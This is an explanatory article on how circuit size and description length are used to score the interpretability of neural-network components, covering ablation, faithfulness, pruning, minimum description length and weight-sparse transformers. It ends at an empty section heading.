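# Circuit size and description length as measures of how interpretable part of a neural network is

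## What it means to measure a circuit by its size or its description length

Researchers use circuit size and description length to score how interpretable a part of a neural network is. Both measures come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs by examining its internal workings. Circuit size is the number of pieces of the network, or of connections between pieces, needed for one task. Description length is the length, in bits, of the message that would specify something about the network in a code that sender and receiver have agreed on beforehand. Researchers treat a smaller number as better on both measures.

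Interpretability research exists because nobody writes a neural network's workings by hand. Engineers design the training procedure, and training sets the weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how strongly each part of the network influences the next. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others (OpenAI, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025), and most neurons seem to do many distinct jobs. One response is to look for a small part of the network that does one identifiable job, and measure how small it is.

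### Drawing a transformer as a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two modules. The attention module moves information from one token position to another, and it consists of several attention heads working in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the list at each position separately, using a bank of neurons. Neither module overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer ℓ the list is a running total, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in this form:

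h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the list that encodes the input token. Researchers call the running total the residual stream and each entry in it a residual channel. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every possible next token.

Because the total is a sum of separate contributions, researchers can ask which contributions a given prediction depends on, so it is natural to draw the model as a graph. A node is a unit that a researcher can keep or remove, such as a neuron or an attention head. An edge is a connection through which one node's output affects another node. All edges point forward, from input to output, so the graph has no loops. A circuit is a sub-network of nodes and the edges between them that is said to carry out one task.

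In the finest-grained count, an edge is a single nonzero weight. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses this count. In its example of the smallest possible MLP circuit, one neuron takes its input from one residual channel and adds its output to one residual channel, which makes three nodes and two edges. Other researchers use whole attention heads as nodes, so a circuit with few nodes can contain a great many weights.

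### Switching parts off

Suppose a model must close a string in Python code. The closing quote must match the opening one, whether single or double. To find out which nodes matter, researchers use ablation. They replace a node's activation (the value it takes on a given input) with a fixed value or some other substitute, run the model, and see whether it still picks the right quote.

Zero ablation uses the simplest substitute, zero, but this may be an abnormal value for the node. If a neuron's value is always between 4.5 and 5.5, later nodes may have come to depend on a background level of about 5. Setting the neuron to zero would then disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation sets the node to its average over some collection of texts, which removes the variation but keeps the background level.

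The choice of texts to average over affects what information the ablation removes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Zero ablation gave them noisy results, so they switched to averages. Every such sentence repeats one of its names, and averaging over these sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Gao and colleagues average over the model's training data.

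Researchers can also replace the deleted nodes' values with values from a contrasting input, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes for edges outside the circuit. When Gao and colleagues tried this kind of substitution in early experiments, they got good scores more easily but found the circuits less satisfying. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two contrasting prompts used the same variable name, so the part of the model that copies the name didn't affect the test result and was left out of the circuit. A circuit's size therefore depends partly on what researchers substitute for the deleted nodes.

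Ablation can test whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning the model still does the task when everything else is ablated, and whether it is necessary, meaning the model fails when only the circuit is ablated. Sufficiency alone is weak evidence, since a network may contain several parts that could each do the task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tests necessity carefully. After finding edges that sufficed for a task about animacy, the researchers removed them from the full model and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of edges of the same size. They then searched the reduced network for a backup circuit and found no strong one. Other models do have backups. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that take over the copying of names only when the usual heads are ablated. In such a model, removing the nodes that normally perform a task can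 cause less damage than their role would suggest.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reflects what the full model actually computes. Nobody can read it off directly, so papers score it through outputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

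If the full model scores 4 on the task, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 3.7, faithfulness is (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.9. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares the probabilities that the circuit and the full model assign to each possible next token, and distinguishes this comparison from sufficiency, the share of test cases the circuit gets right. A circuit that gives the correct quote a probability of 99% where the model gives it 60% gets every case right but doesn't match the model's probabilities. A circuit could also match the outputs perfectly through different intermediate steps, so Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness (same outputs) from explanatory faithfulness (same intermediate steps).

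Pruning is the search for the fewest nodes or edges that keep the task loss, the model's error on one task, below a chosen target. Trying every subset is infeasible because even a model with only 100 nodes has about 10³⁰ of them. Arora and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked nodes. Gao and colleagues attach an on-off switch to every node and train the switches to lower both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The nodes or edges that remain form the circuit, and their number is the circuit size. Because the search is approximate, this number is an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit that would meet the target.

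### Counting in bits

The idea of description length comes from data compression. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. Regularity makes a short description possible, so one can look for regularity by looking for short descriptions.

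The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns this into a rule for choosing between accounts of the same data. In its basic form one prefers the account H that makes the following sum smallest, where D is the data:

L(H) + L(D | H)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the account, and the second is the number needed to state whatever the account leaves unexplained. Grünwald's example is a curve drawn through scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but misses most points, and correcting each miss takes more bits. A curve that wiggles through every point needs no corrections but takes many bits to describe. The total is usually smallest for a curve between these two extremes.

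For an account that predicts with probabilities, the standard form of the second term is −log₂ P(D | H). An outcome the account gave probability 0.5 adds 1 bit, and one it gave 0.9 adds about 0.15 bits. This is the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, as Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) note in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, so task loss already counts the bits left unexplained.

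The first term can be worked out for an invented network with one million possible edges. Someone wants to tell a colleague which nine of them form a circuit. Picking one item from M equally likely ones takes log₂ M bits, and the number of ways to choose nine edges from a million is C(1,000,000, 9), so the message takes

log₂ C(1,000,000, 9) ≈ 161 bits.

For a circuit of 144 edges, sixteen times as many, the figure is

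log₂ C(1,000,000, 144) ≈ 2,040 bits.

A 16-fold difference in edges has become roughly a 13-fold difference in bits. The reason is that the order of the edges does not matter. Naming nine edges one after another would cost about 179 bits, of which 18 are wasted on the order. With 144 edges the waste is 830 bits out of 2,870, so each edge in the larger circuit comes out cheaper. (The numbers are not arbitrary. Nine is the edge count of the string-closing circuit in Gao and colleagues' paper, and sixteen is roughly the factor by which circuits shrank in their weight-sparse models, networks trained so that most weights are exactly zero.)

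If the network had ten times as many edges and the nine-edge circuit stayed the same, the circuit's edge count would still be nine. The message describing it would be about 30 bits longer, because each edge would have to be identified among ten times as many candidates.

All this says only which edges are present. The values of their weights cost further bits, and how many depends on the precision. At 8 bits per weight the totals look like this:

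| Edges in circuit | Possible edges in network | Bits to say which edges | Bits for the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 million | 161 | 72 | 233 |
| 144 | 1 million | 2,040 | 1,152 | 3,192 |
| 9 | 10 million | 191 | 72 | 263 |

The choice of eight bits is arbitrary, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) identifies the need to make such a choice as a weakness of the two-part method for neural networks. Abudy and colleagues store weights as fractions, so 1/10 has a shorter description than 1117/50,000, even though 1/10 is the larger number. They also point out that the digits of a single weight could in principle encode an entire body of text. A network with such a weight could look very simple by its edge count, but not by a description length that accounts for the precision of its weights.

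The second term of the formula can change the ranking. Suppose the nine-edge circuit gives the correct quote a probability of 0.9 on every prompt and the 144-edge circuit gives it 0.99. The smaller circuit then leaves 0.152 bits per prompt unexplained and the larger one 0.0145. Over 1,000 prompts, the smaller circuit has the lower total, at about 385 bits against 3,207. Beyond about 21,500 prompts, the larger one has the lower total. Circuit researchers usually avoid this dependence on the number of prompts by fixing the permitted error in advance and minimising size alone. Gauderis and colleagues defend the same choice for explanations in general. They argue that the network is fully available for inspection, so there is no noise in the data to trade off against length, and one can set a required faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that meets it.

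Any code has to be fixed before anyone sees which circuit was found. Otherwise, someone could assign the codeword "1" to that circuit and report a description length of one bit. There is still some choice among codes fixed in advance, and one that used the fact that a circuit's edges connect would give shorter messages than the codes above.

### Three things that can be short

"Short description" can refer to the sub-network, to the record of what the network does on one input, or to the explanation a person gives. These can differ greatly in length. For example, a network that turns lower-case letters into capitals could have one edge from each of the 26 letters to its capital. The sub-network would then have 26 edges, while the record for any single input would have one edge, since only one letter is present. The explanation would be "it capitalises the letter".

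Suppose we rewire the 26 edges so that each letter leads to a different capital, picked at random. Two of the measures stay the same, because the sub-network still has 26 edges and the record is still one edge per input. But the explanation is now a list of 26 pairs, which takes about 88 bits to specify.

Research programmes differ in what they try to shorten. Pruning shortens the sub-network, while two other methods shorten the record for each input. These are sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, and parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into a sum of simple parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for a split in which each input needs as few parts as possible, but they leave open which kind of description must be short for interpretability. The length of the explanation is the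 hardest to specify because it depends on who receives it. "It capitalises the letter" is a short explanation only for someone who knows the alphabet, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity varies with the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing ability.

### Why size might stand in for understanding

One argument for using size as a proxy, measured in place of interpretability itself, is that larger circuits take more work to understand. A person has to work out what each node represents and what each edge contributes, which takes an afternoon or a day for nine edges but may never be finished for thousands. Gao and colleagues also argue that if a model is easy to untangle, each simple behaviour should have its own compact circuit, so a large circuit suggests that the computation for one task is mixed up with the computations for others.

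These measures rest on an assumption that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states for the whole field, namely that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the network's behaviour, and that a sparse subset of the network runs that algorithm. If this holds, finding the subset brings us much closer to finding the algorithm. The measures are also practical, because a computer can count edges for hundreds of models without anyone inspecting them, and a training method can optimise a number that a computer can calculate.

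None of this guarantees that people understand smaller circuits better. The rewired alphabet has as few edges as the orderly one, and a circuit may be small because pruning removed something the model uses. Gao and colleagues write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability", and they also interpreted three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. Testing whether size tracks human understanding requires a separate measure of understanding, such as how well people who have studied a circuit predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and a check on whether that measure rises as circuits get smaller.

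## How the unit of counting changes the size of a circuit in ordinary models

A dense model is an ordinary network in which almost all weights are nonzero. It has no clear boundaries between its parts, so researchers have to choose a unit before they can measure the size of a circuit. They have tried attention heads, connections between heads, learned features, neurons and single weights. For tasks as simple as picking the right name or verb, their counts range from 26 to about 100,000.

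### Twenty-six attention heads

Researchers have often returned to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. Some heads detect that John has appeared before, others use this to steer attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues also counted each head separately at each token position, which makes the same circuit 1.1% of the model.

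Accuracy here is the score the model gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one. The full model averages 3.56. With all other heads ablated, the circuit falls 0.46 short of this, so it keeps 87% of the full model's performance.

They also checked that the circuit contained no idle heads. Because a backup can take over from a removed head, the minimality criterion asks, for each head v in the circuit C, whether v matters after the removal of some set K of other heads:

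minimality score of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Here F is the average score difference, which is 3.56 for the full model. For each of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues found a set K that gave a minimality score of at least 1% of that value.

A circuit that passes this test isn't necessarily the smallest one that works. A 13-head circuit came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because they also wanted it to behave like the model when they removed more heads from both. After these removals, the model often still did the task using backup heads, which the 13-head circuit lacked. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this second test, in which a search for the worst set of heads to remove left the scores of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart.

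### Edges between components

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the removal of edges in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the value flowing along it with the value from a contrasting prompt. It then measures the KL divergence between the probabilities assigned by the circuit and the full model, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ more. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. A higher τ generally gives a smaller circuit.

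To test the algorithm, they redrew published circuits as sets of edges. They split each head into its query and key, which together determine where the head attends, and its value, which determines what it copies. They also added the MLPs as nodes. The 26 heads became 1,041 edges out of about 32,900. On their prompts, this circuit had a score difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the full model's 4.11.

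Some of these edges exist only because of how the researchers chose to draw the graph. Conmy and colleagues connected every member of one group of heads to every member of another wherever Wang and colleagues' diagram links the two groups. They faced a similar choice with the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Read literally, the published circuit includes every earlier connection into certain heads, and those connections would have made up more than half of its edges. Of these, they kept only the ones from early MLPs, which gave a circuit of 262 edges. One ACDC run on this task kept 68 edges, all of them in the published circuit.

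ACDC tests edges one at a time, which is slow and can miss how edges work together. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) instead attach an adjustable switch to every edge and train all the switches at once. On indirect object identification, their circuit was as faithful as ACDC's, which had 2.65 times as many edges.

The method is fast enough to use on CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions built from "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not". When the prompt gave an instruction, the circuit had 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges and got 79.25% of cases right, against 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave three worked examples instead, the circuit had 1,464 edges and got 87.25% right, against 89.25% for the full model.

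The first of these circuits happens to have the same number of edges as the redrawn indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. But those edges are 0.03% of its model's total, compared with 3% for the GPT-2 small circuit, and each one joins much larger components. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of the first circuit by hand, and they say such circuits are still challenging to interpret.

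### Features and neurons

Attention heads and MLPs each tend to do many jobs, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the features of sparse autoencoders as nodes in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, matches a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". Fewer than 100 of these nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

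This comparison is biased toward features. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and in this case they missed 1–15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues put the missing part into "error" nodes, each of which holds a list of numbers, while a neuron holds only one. They warn that these nodes cannot be fairly compared to neurons. Performance collapsed when they deleted the error nodes of the residual stream. The circuit they annotated by hand was also less faithful than the headline result suggests. To keep the work manageable, they raised the cut-off for including a node, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

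Naming a feature also takes six more bits than naming a channel, because the dictionaries have 64 features for every channel. For 100 nodes, that adds 600 bits, which is too few to cancel the advantage over 1,500 neurons. But this total leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

Arora and colleagues found that the gap depends heavily on where in the MLP researchers count. An MLP first computes the values of its neurons, and a matrix then spreads each value across all the channels of the MLP's output. Earlier comparisons had treated those output channels as the neurons, so a single active neuron showed up as activity in thousands of channels. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues counted the neurons before the spreading step, and circuits for verb agreement shrank about 100-fold.

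A better way of ranking neurons closed the rest of the gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's influence by averaging over several steps between a contrasting input and the real one. The replacement, RelP, approximates the model's nonlinear operations by linear ones around a given input and needs only one pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the performance. But starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get just over 80% faithfulness.

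Arora and colleagues also revisited one of Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs, for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. These graphs trace a model's response to one prompt through the features of cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the model's MLPs with a few active features. Arora and colleagues kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the output score, which left 257. From these they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same groups as Anthropic's features ("Texas", "say a capital" and so on). Their diagram shows only these 23, less than a tenth of the neurons that passed the cut-off. They point out that Anthropic's researchers had not run their tracing method with plain neurons instead of transcoder features, so nobody knows how much the features reduced the graphs' size. They also concede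 that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Edges inside a weight matrix

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders need training of their own. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take nodes directly from the weights. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices with many zeros:

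W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit. The unit computes a weighted sum of some of the inputs and passes the result, weighted again, to some of the outputs. A circuit's edges are the nonzero weights in the columns and rows of its units.

Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the top few, and set the others to their averages. Sufficiency is the task score after this pruning divided by the score before it. Necessity is the drop in score when they ablate the chosen units instead. They compare two methods only if the resulting models, before any pruning, have losses on ordinary text within 0.001 of each other.

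They first replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. On all four tasks, including greater-than and indirect object identification, their method reached the same sufficiency and necessity with fewer edges than transcoders or a form of parameter decomposition. The result also held for one matrix in Qwen2.5 models and in Qwen3.5-27B. As a control, they split the GPT-2 matrix into dense factors that reproduce it exactly, and those circuits needed more edges, so the reduction comes from the zeros, not the splitting.

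The units are still large. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a dense unit has 3,840 edges. Yan and colleagues used about 767 units per matrix in an experiment covering all layers. If those units together had half as many nonzero weights as the original matrix, each would have roughly 1,500 edges on average. A circuit of ten such units would have about 15,000 edges, with the rest of the model still running intact.

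Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once. After they fine-tuned the remaining weights, the model's loss was 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45 and needed 140 times as much text. The two models' circuits were similar in size on two of the four tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuit of the model trained from scratch barely lowered that model's score, or even raised it. This may be little evidence about the circuit, since the score of a model that already performs a task poorly can't fall much further.

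### Why 26 heads are not simpler than 100 neurons

An attention head has far more weights than an MLP neuron. In GPT-2 small, each head has four matrices of 768 × 64 weights, or 196,608 in total. Each neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, or 1,536 in total. The table compares Wang and colleagues' circuit with a hypothetical circuit of 100 neurons in the same model, leaving out small terms such as biases.

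| Circuit | Weights inside the counted nodes | Weights in parts that nobody counts or ablates |
|---|---|---|
| 26 heads | 5.1 million | 56.6 million (all MLPs) |
| 100 neurons | 0.15 million | 28.3 million (all heads) |

At 8 bits per weight, the heads take about 41 million bits to write down and the neurons 1.2 million. Wang and colleagues never ablated MLPs when they tested their circuit, so about 73% of the weights in the model's layers were running during those tests. The MLPs contribute to the task, because the model could no longer do it when the researchers removed all but the first MLP.

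One can defend counting heads as nodes because a short phrase sometimes describes a head well. Wang and colleagues say that three of their heads copy names. They tested this by checking whether each head, given a name, would put that name among its top five outputs. All three did so more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. If such a description holds, a reader can ignore the head's 196,608 weights.

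But the circuit diagram doesn't supply that summary. The heads that steer attention away from John send two signals, one for which name occurred twice and one for where that name first appeared. The diagram shows both as a single connection, and researchers needed separate experiments to tell them apart. Conmy and colleagues describe a head in another model that does a different job at each of two token positions. Their algorithm's output could not show this because the algorithm treated the head as one node.

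If the whole model counted as a single node, the circuit would have size one and perfect faithfulness, but nobody would learn anything from it. Gao and colleagues instead use nodes as small as single neurons and channels in their weight-sparse models.

### Smaller circuits from different networks

A circuit can also shrink because the network has changed. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues trained image classifiers with an added penalty that pushes the network to divide into clusters that do not interact. One of their measures was effective circuit size, the size of the circuit behind a given output. Training with the penalty made the circuits smaller but did not make the clusters more specialised by task.

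The design of the attention module also seems to matter. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families on indirect object identification, factual recall and continuing repeated patterns. Circuits were far more concentrated in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values, than in models of similar size with standard attention. Within Qwen2.5, the circuit for factual recall collapsed to a single bottleneck above a certain model size, which is evidence against the assumption that larger models always have more spread-out circuits. The comparison between families is weaker evidence about the attention design, because they also differ in training data and other ways. Grouped-query attention also changes the unit of counting, since a head that shares its keys and values is no longer a self-contained part.

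### What must match before two counts are comparable

Two circuit sizes are comparable only if the unit, ablation, target accuracy, task and search method are the same. Conmy and colleagues' results for one small model show how much the target accuracy matters. The model has only attention heads, and its task is to predict the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Earlier researchers had found an eight-head circuit by hand.

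| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Score of right name minus wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads, all connections between them | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Hand-made circuit, only the proposed connections | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, strict threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, loose threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, maximising the score difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

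The 34-edge circuit is the smallest, but on average it scores a wrong name above the correct one. The circuit that stays closest to the full model's probabilities is more than seven times larger. Readers can learn almost nothing from a circuit's size unless its accuracy is reported too.

The sizes of two circuits are comparable only if their units share a definition as well as a name. Arora and colleagues count a neuron once for each token position where it matters, while Conmy and colleagues count a head once for the whole prompt. The same parts must also be left unablated for both circuits, since otherwise one can rely on parts that the other cannot.

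Changing the ablation can raise or lower the count. The settings that gave 98 edges in the table gave 177 with zero ablation, and the resulting circuit matched the model much less well. Zero ablation worked better on two tiny transformers whose correct circuits are known because a compiler built them from short programs. ACDC recovered both circuits exactly with zero ablation but did poorly with values from contrasting inputs.

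Comparing circuits on the same task requires using the same prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues tested indirect object identification with one sentence template and with 30. With one template, ACDC did about as well as Edge Pruning unless the circuits were very small. With 30, ACDC's smallest circuits matched the model worse than a random choice between the two names would. Differences in prompts also partly explain why the 26-head circuit scored 87% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 79% in tests by Conmy and colleagues, who used a single template and a different ablation.

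The search method can also make a large difference. With 200 examples and 96.6% of edges removed, Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the model, ACDC's had 0.92, and the circuit from a faster method that ranks edges by gradients had 3.47. A researcher who used only the gradient method might conclude that the task needs a far larger circuit than it does.

When the two circuits come from different models, the models should be about equally capable, so Yan and colleagues match the models' loss before pruning. Like Arora and colleagues, they also plot accuracy against circuit size, so that readers can compare methods at any target. If two curves cross, the method that gives the smaller circuit depends on the accuracy required.

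## Weight-sparse transformers: how circuit size was measured and compared with dense models

Most of the methods above search for small circuits in dense networks. Gao and colleagues instead trained weight-sparse networks, which have few connections, and compared their circuits with those of dense models. At the same pretraining loss (the average error in predicting the next token of the training text), the weight-sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how they trained the models, which tasks they chose, how they searched for circuits and what they counted.

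### Training with few connections

The models are GPT-2-style transformers, most with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. They learned to predict Python code generated by two OpenAI models. The dataset has 35 billion tokens, 10 billion of which are especially simple and repetitive code. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple code would make circuits easier to find in small models, but they did not test this. Some of their smaller experiments used only the simple code.

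Each training step starts with an ordinary optimiser update to every weight, including those at zero. The algorithm then keeps a fixed fraction of the weights in each matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to be kept, so the connections can change during training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

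Training starts with a dense network, and the fraction of nonzero weights falls steadily until it reaches its target halfway through training. For the largest and sparsest models, a slower decline over the first 80% of training worked better. The learning rate has to rise as the fraction of nonzero weights falls, and without this increase the gradual decline brought no benefit.

The models' activations are also sparse, though less so than their weights. Gao and colleagues keep only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values at each location where they define nodes. This limit improved the trade-off between pretraining loss and circuit size, but a much stricter one made it worse.

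One component, a bigram table, stays dense. It adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise which tokens commonly follow one another. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. These aren't counted as edges, because the table contains no nodes. For string closing this seems harmless, because the two versions of the prompt differ only in the opening quote, and the table uses only the latest token.

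### Twenty tasks and a search for the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand. In each one, the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. Six of them show the range:

| The choice | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Single or double closing quote | The quote that opened the string |
| `.add` or `+=` after a variable | Whether the variable began as a set or a string |
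| One closing bracket or two | How deeply the list is nested |
| Open a file for reading or writing | The file's name |
| `enumerate` or `range` in a loop | Whether the loop has two variables or one |
| A default value for a function argument, or none | Whether earlier arguments had defaults |

For each task, the researchers look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15. This loss, measured in natural-log units, corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. Assigning 50% to each of the two answers would give a loss of 0.69.

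The search trains the on-off switches described earlier, one for each node. A switch can control a module's read from a residual channel, its write to one, an MLP neuron, or a query, key or value channel inside an attention head. Each switch has the same setting for all prompts and token positions, so a node that matters for only one prompt is either included in the circuit for the whole task or left out. The search uses mean ablation.

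Behind every switch is a number between −1 and 1, and the node is on when this number is positive. Training needs to know how the loss would change if the number moved a little, but a switch that jumps from off to on gives no such information. The algorithm therefore pretends, when it computes the adjustments, that the jump is a smooth S-shaped curve. It adjusts the numbers to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

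Tuning of c starts at 0.0001. At that value, removing a node is worthwhile if it raises the task loss by less than 0.0001.

After this training, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the circuit exactly reaches the target loss. They also rescale the circuit's output scores with a multiplier and a shift, because ablation often leaves the scores badly calibrated. This rescaling can determine whether a circuit meets the target. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a circuit always scores the right one a point higher. Its probability for the right answer is 73% and its loss is 0.31, which misses the target. Multiplying the scores by 3 raises the probability to 95% and lowers the loss to 0.05, which meets the target, without changing the nodes or edges. Gao and colleagues write that they are unsure whether the rescaling is principled.

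The search has many settings, such as c and the learning rate. An automatic tuner tries 256 combinations for each pairing of model and task, or 5,120 pruning runs per model. The first runs generally give poor results and the last ones are much better, so the reported circuit sizes depend on how long the tuner ran. Tuning each model separately makes the comparison fairer, because settings that suit a sparse model could work badly on a dense one. Learned switches found much smaller circuits at every target loss than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect.

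### Pruning nodes but counting edges

The score is the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights, between the nodes that remain after the switches have removed the others. Gao and colleagues combine the counts from the 20 tasks with a geometric mean, so that a single huge circuit cannot dominate the score. If one task needs 10 edges and another needs 1,000, the ordinary average is 505 but the geometric mean is 100. However, with two tasks, a 16-fold difference between geometric means could come from a 2-fold reduction on one task and a 128-fold reduction on the other.

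A circuit in a sparse model can have fewer edges than one in a dense model even when both have the same number of nodes. For example, an MLP circuit might read from 10 residual channels, use 10 neurons and write to 10 channels. In a dense model, every channel connects to every neuron, so these 30 nodes have 200 edges. In a sparse model where each neuron has two incoming and two outgoing connections within the circuit, 30 nodes have only 40 edges, a 5-fold reduction even though pruning has removed no more nodes.

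Removing nodes reduces the number of edges more than proportionally. If the dense circuit kept a quarter of the nodes in each group, with the same density of connections between them, it would have a sixteenth of the edges. A 16-fold difference in edges could therefore come from four times fewer nodes, from much sparser connections between the same number of nodes, or from a mixture of the two. At least part of the difference seems to come from the number of nodes, because *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication that counts nodes, found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks and a weaker, less consistent reduction on the third.

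The dense model is also at a disadvantage because nobody tried to remove its unimportant edges. A weight of 0.0001 between two kept nodes counts as much as a weight of 5. Edge pruning like that of Bhaskar and colleagues would probably remove many of the dense model's edges and fewer of the sparse model's, since training had already removed most of the sparse model's edges. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be ideal, and say they pruned nodes because it is computationally simpler. Without pruning the edges of both models, one can't tell how much of the 16-fold difference would remain.

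Counting edges also treats all edges as about equally hard to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single MLP weights in one of Gao and colleagues' released models. They set a weight to zero, found where in the text the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that covered everything would pass automatically.

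On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably had a rule that passed the test. In a cleaner comparison, between two models with the same architecture that were both trained on simple stories, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. This suggests that an edge in a sparse model is easier to describe on average, a difference that counting edges doesn't capture. But most edges in the sparse models also failed the test. Some have effects too small to measure, and others may matter in several unrelated situations that no short rule covers.

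### The 16-fold difference and the necessity test

The main comparison is between one sparse and one dense model with the same pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues varied the target task loss and averaged circuit size over the tasks at each target. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at every target, so the result doesn't depend on choosing 0.15. In both models, adding edges could make circuits as accurate as desired.

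The figure depends on this particular pair of models. Gao and colleagues warn that they ran their experiments at different times with slightly different settings, which makes numbers from different plots hard to compare. For example, the nine-edge circuit for closing strings comes from an older model. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the released code, that model has 118 million weights, including zeros, and its training method differed somewhat from the published one. The guide also lists several rounds of pruning, with different versions of the algorithm and either 256 or 768 tuning steps, so it helps to check that two released circuits come from the same round before comparing them.

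Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits are necessary by ablating only their nodes. Task performance collapsed, and was slightly worse when they ablated the larger, more accurate circuits.

The ablation result is good evidence that the nodes matter, but weaker evidence about the edges. OpenAI's announcement describes the test as deleting a few edges, but the paper describes ablating nodes, which usually have connections outside the circuit. In the string-closing circuit, the two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. Ablating those four nodes also disables the other 32 edges. To show that the nine edges are necessary, one would have to cut only those nine.

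### The case for mean ablation

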